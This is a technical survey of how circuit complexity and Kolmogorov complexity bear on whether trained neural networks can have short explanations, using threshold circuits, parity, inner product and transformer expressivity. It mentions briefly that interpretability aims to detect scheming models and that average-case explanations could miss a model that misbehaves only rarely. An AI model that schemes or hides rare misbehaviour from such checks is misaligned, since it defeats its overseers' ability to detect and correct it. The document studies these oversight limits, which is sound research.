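# Circuit complexity and the shortest possible explanation of a neural network

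## Neural networks as circuits, and what an explanation of one is for

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain step by step how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, is the study of how large a device made of simple logical parts must be to compute a given function. The two fields are connected because a neural network is such a device, and so is any explanation of it that is precise enough to run. A proof that no small device of some kind computes a function therefore also proves that a network that has learned the function has no short explanation of that kind.

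### What interpretability researchers are after

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these weights, of which a large model has billions, by adjusting them until the network does well on its training examples. The people who built the network therefore know every number inside it but cannot explain how it arrives at an answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares these builders to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly but does not yet understand the system as a whole.

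Much of the field's work explains one behaviour at a time, but the stated goal is often to explain the entire network. OpenAI, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes mechanistic interpretability as seeking to "completely reverse engineer a model's computations", and hopes this will improve oversight and give early warning of unsafe behaviour. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two reasons for this goal. Some hypotheses about a model, for instance that it is scheming, are hard to tell apart by looking only at its behaviour. Future systems will also probably differ a good deal from present ones, so a safety method is more likely to keep working if its users know why it works now. Gao concedes that "full understanding" has no precise definition. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), however, report in *A Pragmatic Vision for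 Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from reverse engineering to more immediate problems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has a definition of explanation that can be scored. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation of a network is an estimate of its performance, derived by reasoning from its weights and not by running it on samples. The score is the total surprise, in bits, of the facts the researchers had to check along the way and of the network's true accuracy given the estimate. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By that standard, the largest network the researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter network that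 finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but did not succeed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate stages also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. Circuit complexity deals only with outputs, but its results can still rule out both. If no small device of a certain kind reproduces the outputs, no explanation of that kind and size can be explanatorily faithful, because it would have to reproduce the outputs too.

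### Boolean circuits and interpretability circuits

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained classifier as a Boolean function that outputs 1 if the network's final sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Text can also be the input if each token (a word or a piece of one) is written in binary, which lengthens the input only by a constant factor.

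A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that computes a Boolean function. Each gate takes bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit, and the last gate gives the value of the function. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so a shallow circuit is a fast parallel computation.

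The familiar gates are AND, which outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1; OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1; and NOT, which reverses a single bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value, and it can compute any of these three functions. With m inputs of weight 1, a threshold of m gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. A single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT.

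A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so complexity theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each number of inputs n, and measure how size grows with n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n. AC0 is the class of functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates compute in polynomial size and constant depth. TC0 is the corresponding class for threshold gates, and it is strictly larger. The majority function, which is 1 when more than half the input bits are 1, is in TC0 but provably not in AC0 (see the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The result that majority is not in AC0 is a lower bound, meaning a proof that every device of a stated kind that computes a function must have at least a stated size. Lower bounds are much harder to find than constructions because the proof has to cover all circuits of the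 stated kind, including those nobody has thought of.

Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" differently, to mean the parts of a network that a given task needs. OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all weights are zero, then pruned them to find such circuits. In one task, the model has to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task consists of five channels of the model's running internal state, two neurons in its first layer, and two channels of a later attention operation, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. One neuron detects quotation marks, the other distinguishes single from double, and the attention operation copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything outside the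 circuit, but failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

An interpretability circuit is a subset of a trained network's components said to produce a given behaviour. It need not account for anything else the network does, whereas a Boolean circuit has an output for every possible input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) note this difference in a footnote to *The Parallelism Tradeoff* and suggest that threshold circuits would be a good formalism for writing down the mechanisms that interpretability researchers extract.

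### A neuron as a threshold gate

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result z through an activation function. If the inputs are bits and the activation is a step function, which gives 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, the neuron is a threshold gate whose threshold is minus the bias. A network of such neurons is a threshold circuit with one gate for each neuron.

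Parity makes a good example. The parity of a string is 1 when the string contains an odd number of ones. For four bits, let s be the number of ones. The hidden layer has four gates, h₁ to h₄, and gate hₖ outputs 1 when s is at least k. The output gate gives these four the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1, and outputs 1 when

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ ≥ 1.

For the input 1011, s = 3, so the first three hidden gates output 1 and the fourth outputs 0. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which reaches the threshold, so the network outputs 1. This is correct because three is odd. For the input 0110, s = 2 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the network correctly outputs 0. The other fourteen inputs work for the same reason. An input with s ones switches on exactly the first s hidden gates, so the alternating sum is 1 for odd s and 0 for even s.

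This circuit has five gates and depth 2. The same design needs n + 1 gates for n input bits, whereas a table of the function has 2ⁿ rows. At n = 20, that is 21 gates compared with 1,048,576 rows.

Modern networks seldom use step activations, because training works by following slopes and a step is flat almost everywhere. A common replacement is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, build a threshold gate from two of these:

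h(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z).

If z is 0 or more, the difference is (z + 1) − z = 1. If z is −1 or less, both terms vanish. Between −1 and 0 the formula would give a fraction, but with bits as inputs and whole numbers as weights z never falls there, and a classical result guarantees that every threshold gate has an equivalent with whole-number weights of moderate length. A threshold circuit therefore becomes a ReLU network with about twice as many units and twice the depth. For four-bit parity the pairs overlap and most of the terms merge, which leaves

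ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3).

For 1011 this comes to 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, as before.

The translation in the other direction, from network to circuit, depends on numerical precision. A computer stores each number in a network with finitely many bits, and constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can multiply and divide such numbers and add up n of them at once. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers, polynomially many units and numbers with polynomially many bits therefore becomes a TC0 circuit. This no longer holds with infinitely precise arithmetic. Krishnan and Mossel give a real-valued function of n bits that no shallow ReLU network of polynomial width outputs exactly, although polynomial-size TC0 circuits produce its leading binary digits to any polynomial length. Real hardware has finite precision, so a proof that TC0 circuits cannot compute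 some function also applies to networks of fixed depth and polynomial size.

### Transformers

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds to every vector a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small feedforward network then acts on each position separately. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a transformer with an input of n tokens uses on the order of log n bits for each number, its whole computation lies in TC0. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the products, the sum of n terms, the exponentials and the division that the averaging requires. The number of layers does not grow with n, so the total depth stays constant.

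Their circuits are also uniform, which means a single algorithm with very little memory can print the circuit for any n. Without such a condition, a circuit family could store a separate answer for each input length and so solve problems that no algorithm can.

Later work has mostly confirmed that precision is the deciding factor. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result from logarithmically to polynomially many bits, so the extra precision does not take a transformer outside TC0. Lower precision, however, makes transformers weaker. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) placed fixed-precision transformers in a class strictly smaller than uniform TC0, which does not include testing whether a string is some number of zeros followed by equally many ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve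 Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that constant-precision transformers are confined to AC0 when the result of every addition is rounded.

These are upper limits, and a transformer might fall well short of them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) obtained exact matches by appending polynomially many blank symbols to the input as working space. With this padding, transformers with constant precision are exactly as powerful as AC0 circuits, and those with growing precision are exactly as powerful as TC0 circuits. Neither the type of attention nor the width of the vectors changes this, as long as each position has room for about log n bits.

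Merrill and Sabharwal note that the limits are asymptotic, so a given transformer may still solve a problem outside TC0 on short enough inputs. The limits also don't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, as a language model does when it writes out a chain of thought before answering. Li and colleagues showed that T such steps let a constant-precision transformer compute anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that logarithmically many steps add nothing beyond AC0 or TC0, while polynomially many, at logarithmic precision, yield exactly P, the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. When Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on tasks such as composing permutations, the models succeeded only with intermediate steps.

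A single pass through a transformer is a wide, shallow threshold circuit, and a chain of thought is the same circuit applied repeatedly to a growing text. Someone who had fully explained the single pass would still have to work out what the repetition computes.

### How closely an explanation must agree

An explanation of a function can agree with it on every input, on all but a small fraction of inputs, or only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The first is exact computation. The other two are average-case notions, which require specifying how likely each input is. Complexity theorists usually assume that all n-bit strings are equally likely, but the text a language model receives is distributed very differently.

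How much the weaker standards help depends on the function. The AND of twenty bits is 1 on only one of its 1,048,576 inputs, so the account "always 0" is wrong on only that input. For the majority of three bits, the first bit alone gives the right answer on six of the eight inputs. But for parity, any rule that ignores even one bit is right on exactly half the inputs, which is no better than guessing. The inputs can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the ignored bit. Within each pair, the parity changes but the rule's answer does not, so the rule is right on exactly one of the two.

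For lower bounds the order of difficulty is reversed, and the approximate case is harder than the exact one. Even if no small circuit computes a function exactly, a small one might still compute it with errors on only one input in a thousand. A proof that no small circuit does noticeably better than chance also rules out rough approximations of that size, so it is harder to find.

Interpretability researchers mostly use average-case standards. Gao would test an explanation by replacing the real activations with simulated ones and checking that the model's performance does not degrade, and ARC's explanations are estimates of average accuracy. Such standards are reasonable for many purposes but poorly suited to catching a scheming model, because if a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, a description of it as harmless is still accurate for all the others.

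Under any of these standards, some account always exists. One can write out the truth table or describe the network gate by gate, which for a function like parity is already far shorter than the table. Interpretability researchers hope for something shorter still, like the sentence "the output is 1 when the number of ones is odd" for the parity network. Translating a network into a circuit doesn't guarantee that the learned function has such a description. When must every account of a function be about as large as the network that computes it?

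## What it means for a function to have no shorter explanation

Whether a function has a short explanation depends on how we measure length. We can count the bits in a description of any kind, the parts of a description in a fixed explanation language, or the steps needed to check that the description is correct. A function can have a tiny explanation by one measure and only enormous ones by another.

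### Bits, parts and the cost of checking

The most permissive measure accepts any computer program as an explanation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }.

Here |p| is the length of the program p, and U is a fixed universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Choosing a different U, which is roughly like choosing a different programming language, changes K(f) by at most the length of a simulator, whatever f is, because a program written for one universal machine will run on another with a simulator in front of it. That constant matters for a function whose shortest program has 200 bits, but hardly at all for one whose shortest program has a billion. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, point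 out two drawbacks that are more serious than this dependence on U. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the definition puts no limit on how long the program runs.

An explanation language consists of a set of permitted descriptions, a rule that maps each description to the function it computes, and a size for each description, such as the number of gates in a circuit or leaves in a decision tree. The complexity of a function f in that language is the size of the smallest description that computes f.

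A description of a function f in any explanation language becomes a program when combined with an interpreter for that language. K(f) is therefore never much larger than the bit length of the best description in another language, though it may be far smaller. For example, one can describe a circuit of S two-input gates on n bits by listing each gate's type (4 bits, since there are 16 types) and its two sources (about log₂(n + S) bits each). Unlike a lower bound on circuit size, which applies only to circuits, a lower bound on K(f) applies to every explanation language.

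The third measure is the work needed to check that an explanation is correct. A short explanation can still take a great deal of computation to verify, and researchers who look for compact proofs of a model's performance try to reduce that computation.

### Almost every function is about as long as its truth table

A truth table for a function on n bits has 2ⁿ entries, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. There are only 2ᵇ − 1 descriptions shorter than b bits, and each specifies at most one function. So in any language, the share of functions with a description more than c bits shorter than the truth table is less than 2⁻ᶜ.

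The truth table of a Boolean function with n = 20 inputs has 1,048,576 bits, and the number of such functions has 315,653 decimal digits. Fewer than one in a million of them has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its table. The fraction with a description at most half as long as the table is below 2^(−524,000).

Claude Shannon used the same idea for circuits in 1949. In the version by Xu (2021), in *Separating Circuits*, each of the S gates has one of 16 types and takes its two inputs from n + S possible wires, which gives (16(n + S)²)^S labelled circuits. The numbering of the gates is arbitrary, so one can divide by S!, the number of ways to reorder them. At most

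(16e(n + S)² / S)^S

functions remain, where e ≈ 2.718. For n = 20 and S = 49,000 this is about 2^1,030,200, so fewer than one function in 2^18,000 has a circuit that small. In general almost every function needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is 52,429 for n = 20. The gate count is smaller than the bit count by a factor of about n because each gate carries about n bits of information, mostly in its wiring. In the example it is 21 bits.

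No function of n bits needs many more than 2ⁿ/n gates. Rossman and Li (2019), in *DeMorgan Circuits and Formulas*, split a function on its last bit into two functions of n − 1 bits and use three gates to choose between them. Repeating the split gives a circuit of 3(2ⁿ − 1) gates, or about 3.1 million for n = 20. After enough splits, the remaining functions have so few input bits that many of them are identical. Oleg Lupanov's 1958 construction computes each distinct function once and reuses the result, which reduces the total to about 2ⁿ/n.

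Tolerating errors makes explanations shorter, but for most functions not short. Suppose a random function on 20 bits has its truth table cut into 16,384 blocks of 64 entries, and an explanation stores only the commoner value in each block. By chance most blocks contain somewhat more of one value than of the other, so this explanation is right on about 55% of inputs, with a table one sixty-fourth as long. For parity the trick fails, because every block is evenly balanced. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, gets around this by first combining the function with an easily computed pseudorandom one, which unbalances enough of the blocks. Every function then has a circuit that is right with probability ½ + γ, under any distribution of inputs, and whose size is of order

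γ²2ⁿ / log(γ²2ⁿ) + n.

A counting argument by Andreev, Clementi and Rolim shows that this size cannot be improved for functions in general. For a fixed γ, it still grows exponentially with n, so most functions have no short explanation even at 55% accuracy.

There are more functions than short descriptions, so some functions must be hard, but this counting argument doesn't identify any of them. A million coin tosses will almost certainly produce the table of a hard function, yet the argument gives no way to confirm that a particular table is hard.

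Most functions have no description much shorter than their truth tables, but this has little bearing on trained networks, because a network is itself a description. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a language model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each takes 56 billion bits. The truth table of a function on 36 bits, which is between four and five characters of text, is longer than that. Any such model that reads more than a few characters therefore computes one of the extremely rare functions that are much simpler than their tables. This doesn't show whether the model has a description much shorter than 56 billion bits. Counting the possible settings of the weights doesn't show this either, since many settings compute the same function and training does not choose among them at random.

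### Rao's limits on explainability

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how simple an explanation is. An explanation of a model f is another function g that approximates it. The complexity of the explanation is K(g), and its error is the distance between the outputs of f and g, either on average or in the worst case.

By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a certain constant, g differs from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

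The theorem is true by definition, because K(f) is the length of the shortest exact program, so no shorter program can be exact. The theorem also does not compare the explanation's length with the network's. If a 56-billion-bit network computed a function with K(f) = 1,000, a 1,000-bit program would explain it perfectly, and the theorem would still hold.

The theorem guarantees only that a shorter program will be wrong on at least one input. Suppose we reverse the output of parity on 20 bits for a thousand inputs chosen at random. An exact program has to record which inputs were reversed, which takes more than 11,000 bits for almost every choice. The short program for ordinary parity omits this information and is wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand.

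Rao has a more substantial theorem about random functions. Its proof shows that for nearly every function on n bits, any explanation shorter than about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For n = 20, that limit is about 189,000 bits. Rao states the theorem with a limit of roughly 2ⁿ − n bits, which is too high. A program could store 60% of the truth table and give the more common answer for the rest, and it would be wrong on at most 20% of inputs. The proof multiplies the number of short programs by the chance that one of them matches a random function on three quarters of inputs, and the product is small only up to the lower limit.

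Other theorems by Rao concern functions of d real numbers between 0 and 1. Such a function f is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L × r. For an explanation with error at most δ, Rao cuts the d-dimensional cube of inputs into mᵈ small cubes and stores the value of f at the centre of each in a table. Every point lies within √d/(2m) of the nearest centre, so m = L√d/(2δ), rounded up, is enough. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the table has 64 values in two dimensions and about 1.1 trillion in ten.

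Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the grid shows only that an explanation of this length is sufficient. A particular function may have a much shorter one. Rao also claims a lower bound, that an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of order L/2^(k/d) or more. A constant function is a counterexample, because it is L-Lipschitz for every L and has a very short exact explanation. The proof wrongly assumes that a k-bit program can produce at most 2^(k+1) different output values, when a very short program that returns its first input can produce infinitely many. Even if the bound were correct, it would require only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows linearly with d, not exponentially.

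A counting argument shows that, in the worst case, the length of the shortest explanation still grows exponentially with the dimension d. If we divide the cube into mᵈ cells, with m slightly below L/(2δ), and give the function a cone of slope L in each cell, pointing either up or down, there are 2^(mᵈ) ways to choose the directions. Any two of these functions differ by more than 2δ somewhere, so no explanation can be within δ of both. Nearly all of them therefore need explanations of about mᵈ bits or more. For L = 1, δ = 0.1 and ten dimensions, m is 4 and the bound is about 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 bits, the size of a truth table on 20 input bits. This is Shannon's argument with cells in place of inputs, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody has shown that training produces functions like these.

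Suzuki and Wang have a result that depends on the task as well as the model. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that a language model gives answer y to prompt x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. They prove that, up to small terms,

length of an exact explanation + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x).

An exact explanation of a model lets us compute Q(y|x), the probability that the model outputs y given input x. About log₂(1/Q(y|x)) more bits are then enough to pick out y. The explanation and these bits together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length is at least C(y|x), the length of the shortest such program. For example, if a model reliably recites a random thousand-digit number on request, any exact explanation of the model has to contain that number.

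The inequality does not rule out a short explanation when the answers are merely unpredictable. A model of coin tosses that gives every sequence the same probability has a one-line explanation, even though most of the sequences have no short program. Suzuki and Wang conclude that language models have only long exact explanations, which requires assuming that no short program predicts text equally well. They assume this because nobody generated good text before large models existed, and they concede that no computation could confirm it. The assumption is plausible, but their conclusion depends mainly on it.

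### Parity has a short program and large circuits

A program for parity starts with the answer 0, reads the bits one at a time and flips the answer at each 1. It works for strings of any length.

Suppose the explanation has to be an OR of ANDs, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. An AND that left out a bit would be wrong on half the inputs it accepts, so every AND must mention all n bits and therefore accepts exactly one input. Since 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs have odd parity, the list needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs.

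Adding layers reduces this number, but the size remains exponential as long as the depth stays constant. Xu presents Johan Håstad's proof that depth-d circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates must have size at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))), for some constant c > 0, to compute parity. Roughly that size is also enough. If the depth can grow with n, parity takes far fewer gates. Rossman and Li give the exact minimum as 3(n − 1) two-input AND and OR gates, not counting NOT gates.

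| Explanation language | Parity of 20 bits | Parity of n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Truth table | 1,048,576 bits | 2ⁿ bits |
| OR of ANDs | 524,288 ANDs | 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs |
| Two-input AND and OR gates, any depth | 57 gates | 3(n − 1) gates |
| Threshold gates, depth 2 | 21 gates | n + 1 gates |
| Program with a loop | a few lines | the same few lines |

Part of the difference comes from loops. Even the compact circuits in the table grow with n, but Rossman and Li point out that a single finite program handles inputs of every length. Once an explanation can contain loops, the size of the smallest circuit no longer measures the explanation's length.

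The gap is even wider for some other functions. One example is the first truth table on 20 bits, in numerical order, that no circuit of 49,000 gates computes. The counting argument guarantees that it exists. A short program can find it by trying every such circuit against each table in turn, so the table has very low Kolmogorov complexity, although no real computer could finish running the program. Yet computing the function takes nearly as many gates as any function on 20 bits needs, even with no limit on depth.

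### The training recipe as an explanation

The training code, data and random seed form a complete description of a trained network, because anyone who has them can recreate every weight if the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly.

This description is not always shorter than the weights, because the text used to train a large language model usually takes up far more bits than the model. But when the training data can be described briefly, the whole description can be much shorter than the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to write down, while the trained networks are large. Many small networks that researchers train on examples generated from a known rule also have a description shorter than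 their weights.

Judged by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero's recipe is an excellent explanation, since it is short and reproduces the network's output on every input. It also meets Suzuki and Wang's standard of complete faithfulness, which requires only that a fixed program can compute the model's behaviour from the explanation. But someone who reads the recipe does not learn how the network evaluates a position or which positions it misjudges. To find out, they would have to train the network and then interpret it.

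Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that deterministic computation cannot significantly increase Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, AlphaZero's networks contain hardly more information than the rules of the game and the algorithm, a conclusion they think "is clearly missing the mark". They propose instead to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

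### Charging for running time

The recipe is short but slow, so an obvious fix is to limit running time. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (2022) defines time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ, as the length of the shortest program that produces an object within a time limit t. If t is less than the time training takes, the recipe no longer qualifies, but the answer now depends on t.

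Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids that choice by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (2022) uses Kt for this reason. But a training run of 10²⁵ steps adds only 83 bits, so the recipe is still an excellent explanation by this measure.

*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) defines a third variant, KT, as the length of a description plus the full time needed to look up any single bit of the object. If the object is a truth table, looking up one bit means computing the function on one input. The total for the recipe is then 10²⁵, because someone who has only the recipe must train the network before getting a first answer. The total for the weights is their length plus the time of one run. Eric Allender and colleagues proved that KT and circuit size are each bounded by a polynomial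 in the other and the number of input bits. KT is therefore roughly equivalent to circuit size at unlimited depth, and parity is still simple by this measure.

Time limits exclude explanations that nobody could run, but they still allow a network's own weights, which are fast to run and hard to understand. With ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, describing one object, and then a second given the first, takes about as many bits as describing them in the opposite order. Goldberg and colleagues note that time limits also break this symmetry in general. They add that the difficulty of recognising or finding short, fast descriptions is connected to unsolved questions about whether secure cryptography is possible.

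A claim that a function has no shorter explanation has to specify an explanation language and a tolerance for error, including the distribution of inputs if the error is an average. For example, an OR of ANDs needs at least 524,288 ANDs to compute the parity of 20 bits without error. But parity does have a short explanation as a program, and also as a threshold circuit, which is much closer to a neural network.

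## Lower bounds for threshold circuits and for circuits in general

The parity of n bits has a short explanation as a threshold circuit, with n + 1 gates in two layers. Such an explanation replaces a large network with a small, shallow one. Complexity theorists have proved that some functions have no small, shallow threshold circuit, and the best understood of these is only slightly more complicated than parity.

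### Inner product needs a third layer

The inner product mod 2 of two strings x and y, each n bits long, is

IP(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ mod 2.

The inner product mod 2 of two bit strings is 1 when the number of positions in which both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For x = 1011 and y = 1110, both strings have a 1 in the first and third positions, so the output is 0.

Three layers of threshold gates can compute inner product. In the first layer, n gates each take the AND of one pair xᵢ, yᵢ. The n + 1 gates of the parity network then check whether an odd number of the results are ones. For 100 pairs of bits, that makes 201 gates, all with weights of 1 or −1. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 1994 result that every threshold circuit for inner product needs a number of gates at least proportional to n, whatever its depth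 and weights, so this design is close to the best possible.

András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and three colleagues proved that depth-two circuits with small weights, which have one hidden layer, need exponentially many gates to compute the inner product. Circuits with two hidden layers need far fewer. In a smaller depth-two circuit, at least one hidden gate would have to correlate noticeably with the inner product, and no such gate does.

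Suppose the output gate checks whether w₁g₁ + … + wₛgₛ ≥ t, where g₁ to gₛ are the hidden gates and the weights are whole numbers. On every input with IP = 1 the sum is at least t, and on every input with IP = 0 it is at most t − 1. The average of the sum over the first group of inputs therefore exceeds the average over the second by at least 1. Write pᵢ for the fraction of the first group on which gᵢ outputs 1, and qᵢ for the corresponding fraction of the second group. Then

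w₁(p₁ − q₁) + … + wₛ(pₛ − qₛ) ≥ 1.

If W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, at least one hidden gate must have |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≥ 1/W.

The proof that no gate correlates this well uses a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. An entry is +1 if the inner product of x and y is 0, and −1 if it is 1. A rectangle consists of the entries where some chosen set of rows meets some chosen set of columns. Any two different rows of the table agree in exactly half the columns, so by a little linear algebra, the +1s and −1s in any rectangle almost cancel. Their sum is at most 2^(3n/2) in absolute value, while the whole table has 2^(2n) entries.

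A hidden gate checks whether u(x) + v(y) ≥ θ, where u(x) is the part of its weighted sum that comes from x and v(y) the part that comes from y. If the weights are −1, 0 or 1, u(x) takes at most n + 1 values. In the rows where u(x) = k, the gate outputs 1 exactly in the columns where v(y) ≥ θ − k, so the inputs it accepts in those rows form a rectangle. All the inputs it accepts therefore form at most n + 1 rectangles. The two answers occur nearly equally often in each rectangle, so |pᵢ − qᵢ| is at most about 2(n + 1)/2^(n/2).

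Together, the two estimates imply that W is at least about 2^(n/2)/(2(n + 1)). For n = 100, that is 5.6 trillion. If the output gate's weights are also 1 or −1, the circuit needs more than five trillion hidden gates, compared with 201 gates in total at depth three.

Allowing hidden weights up to size w only changes n + 1 to nw + 1. Cutting the accepted region into rectangles more carefully gives the same bound for hidden weights of any size. The proof still needs small weights on the output gate, because a few very large weights can make W large without any extra gates.

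### Large weights on the output gate

Jürgen Forster later allowed arbitrary weights on the output gate, provided the hidden gates' weights stay small. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) outlines the argument, which uses the rank of a table of numbers. A table has rank 1 if each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. In general, a table's rank is the smallest number of rank-1 tables that add up to it.

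A rectangle of ones surrounded by zeros has rank 1, so a hidden gate with weights −1, 0 or 1 has a table of rank at most n + 1. Multiplying s such tables by any weights, adding them up and subtracting the threshold gives a table of rank at most s(n + 1) + 1. The signs of its entries must match the inner product, and Forster proved that every table with those signs has rank at least 2^(n/2). At n = 100 the circuit therefore needs at least about 11 trillion hidden gates, whatever its output weights.

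Combining two small circuits of this kind, with a threshold gate of any weights over small-weight gates, does not always give another small one. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives an explicit function on 2n bits that such circuits compute in polynomial size, while the AND of two copies of the function needs size 2^Ω(√n), where Ω(√n) means at least a positive constant times √n once n is large. Researchers who explain a network one behaviour at a time might therefore find a short explanation of this kind for each of two behaviours, but need circuits with an extra layer to explain both together briefly.

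More layers do not always help if only a few gates may be active at once. That restriction is relevant because interpretability researchers often look for features of which only a handful are active on any given input. Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, consider circuits with s gates, depth d and weights up to w, in which at most e gates output 1 on any input. For every function such a circuit computes, they prove

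log₂(rank of the function's table) ≤ e·d·(log₂ s + log₂ w + log₂ n).

The main example, which is as easy to describe as any function in this report, outputs 1 when at least one of xᵢ and yᵢ is 1 in every position i. Without a limit on active gates, n OR gates and one AND gate can compute it. But the function's table has rank 2ⁿ, so a circuit of depth d with weights of size w and at most e active gates needs at least 2^(n/(ed))/(wn) gates. For n = 10,000, d = 5, w = 1 and e = 20, that is about 10²⁶ gates, compared with 10,001 without the limit.

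Uchizawa and Abe make the same claim about inner product. They define rank using arithmetic mod 2, which gives the inner product table a rank of only n and makes the bound trivial. But their proof also works over the real numbers, where the rank is 2ⁿ − 1, so the claim holds.

### Depth two with arbitrary weights

When both layers may have arbitrary weights, the first argument fails because of the output gate's weights, and Forster's fails because of the hidden gates' weights. Nobody has proved an exponential lower bound for any explicit function against such circuits. The known bounds are small powers of n.

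Some lower bounds count wires instead of gates. A wire is a connection into a gate, from an input or another gate, and corresponds to a non-zero weight in a neural network. The number of wires is therefore the closest measure in circuit complexity to a parameter count.

In 2016 Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved that a function defined by Alexander Andreev needs about n^2.5 wires and about n^1.5 gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Half of its n input bits are the truth table of another function on k = log₂(n/2) bits. The other half are split into k blocks, and the parity of each block gives one bit of an address in the table. Andreev's function outputs the entry at that address. For n = 2,048, there are ten blocks of about a hundred bits and a table with 1,024 entries.

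Kane and Williams fix almost all the bits in the blocks at random. A threshold gate that reads many bits then usually has a sum so far from its threshold that the few remaining bits cannot change its output. If one large weight dominates the sum, its bit has probably been fixed. Most gates near the input therefore become constants. The remaining circuit must still compute the small function in the table, which can be any function on k bits. Most such functions need large circuits by Shannon's counting argument, so the original circuit must have been large enough for a circuit of that size to remain. The bound also holds for a circuit that is right on a fraction ½ + ε of inputs, but it shrinks in proportion to ε³.

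Most later improvements use a method that Williams introduced around 2010, which derives lower bounds on circuit size from faster algorithms for analysing circuits. The improvements concern functions in a class called E^NP. An algorithm can compute such a function in time exponential in n if it can also consult an oracle that instantly answers any question in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs.

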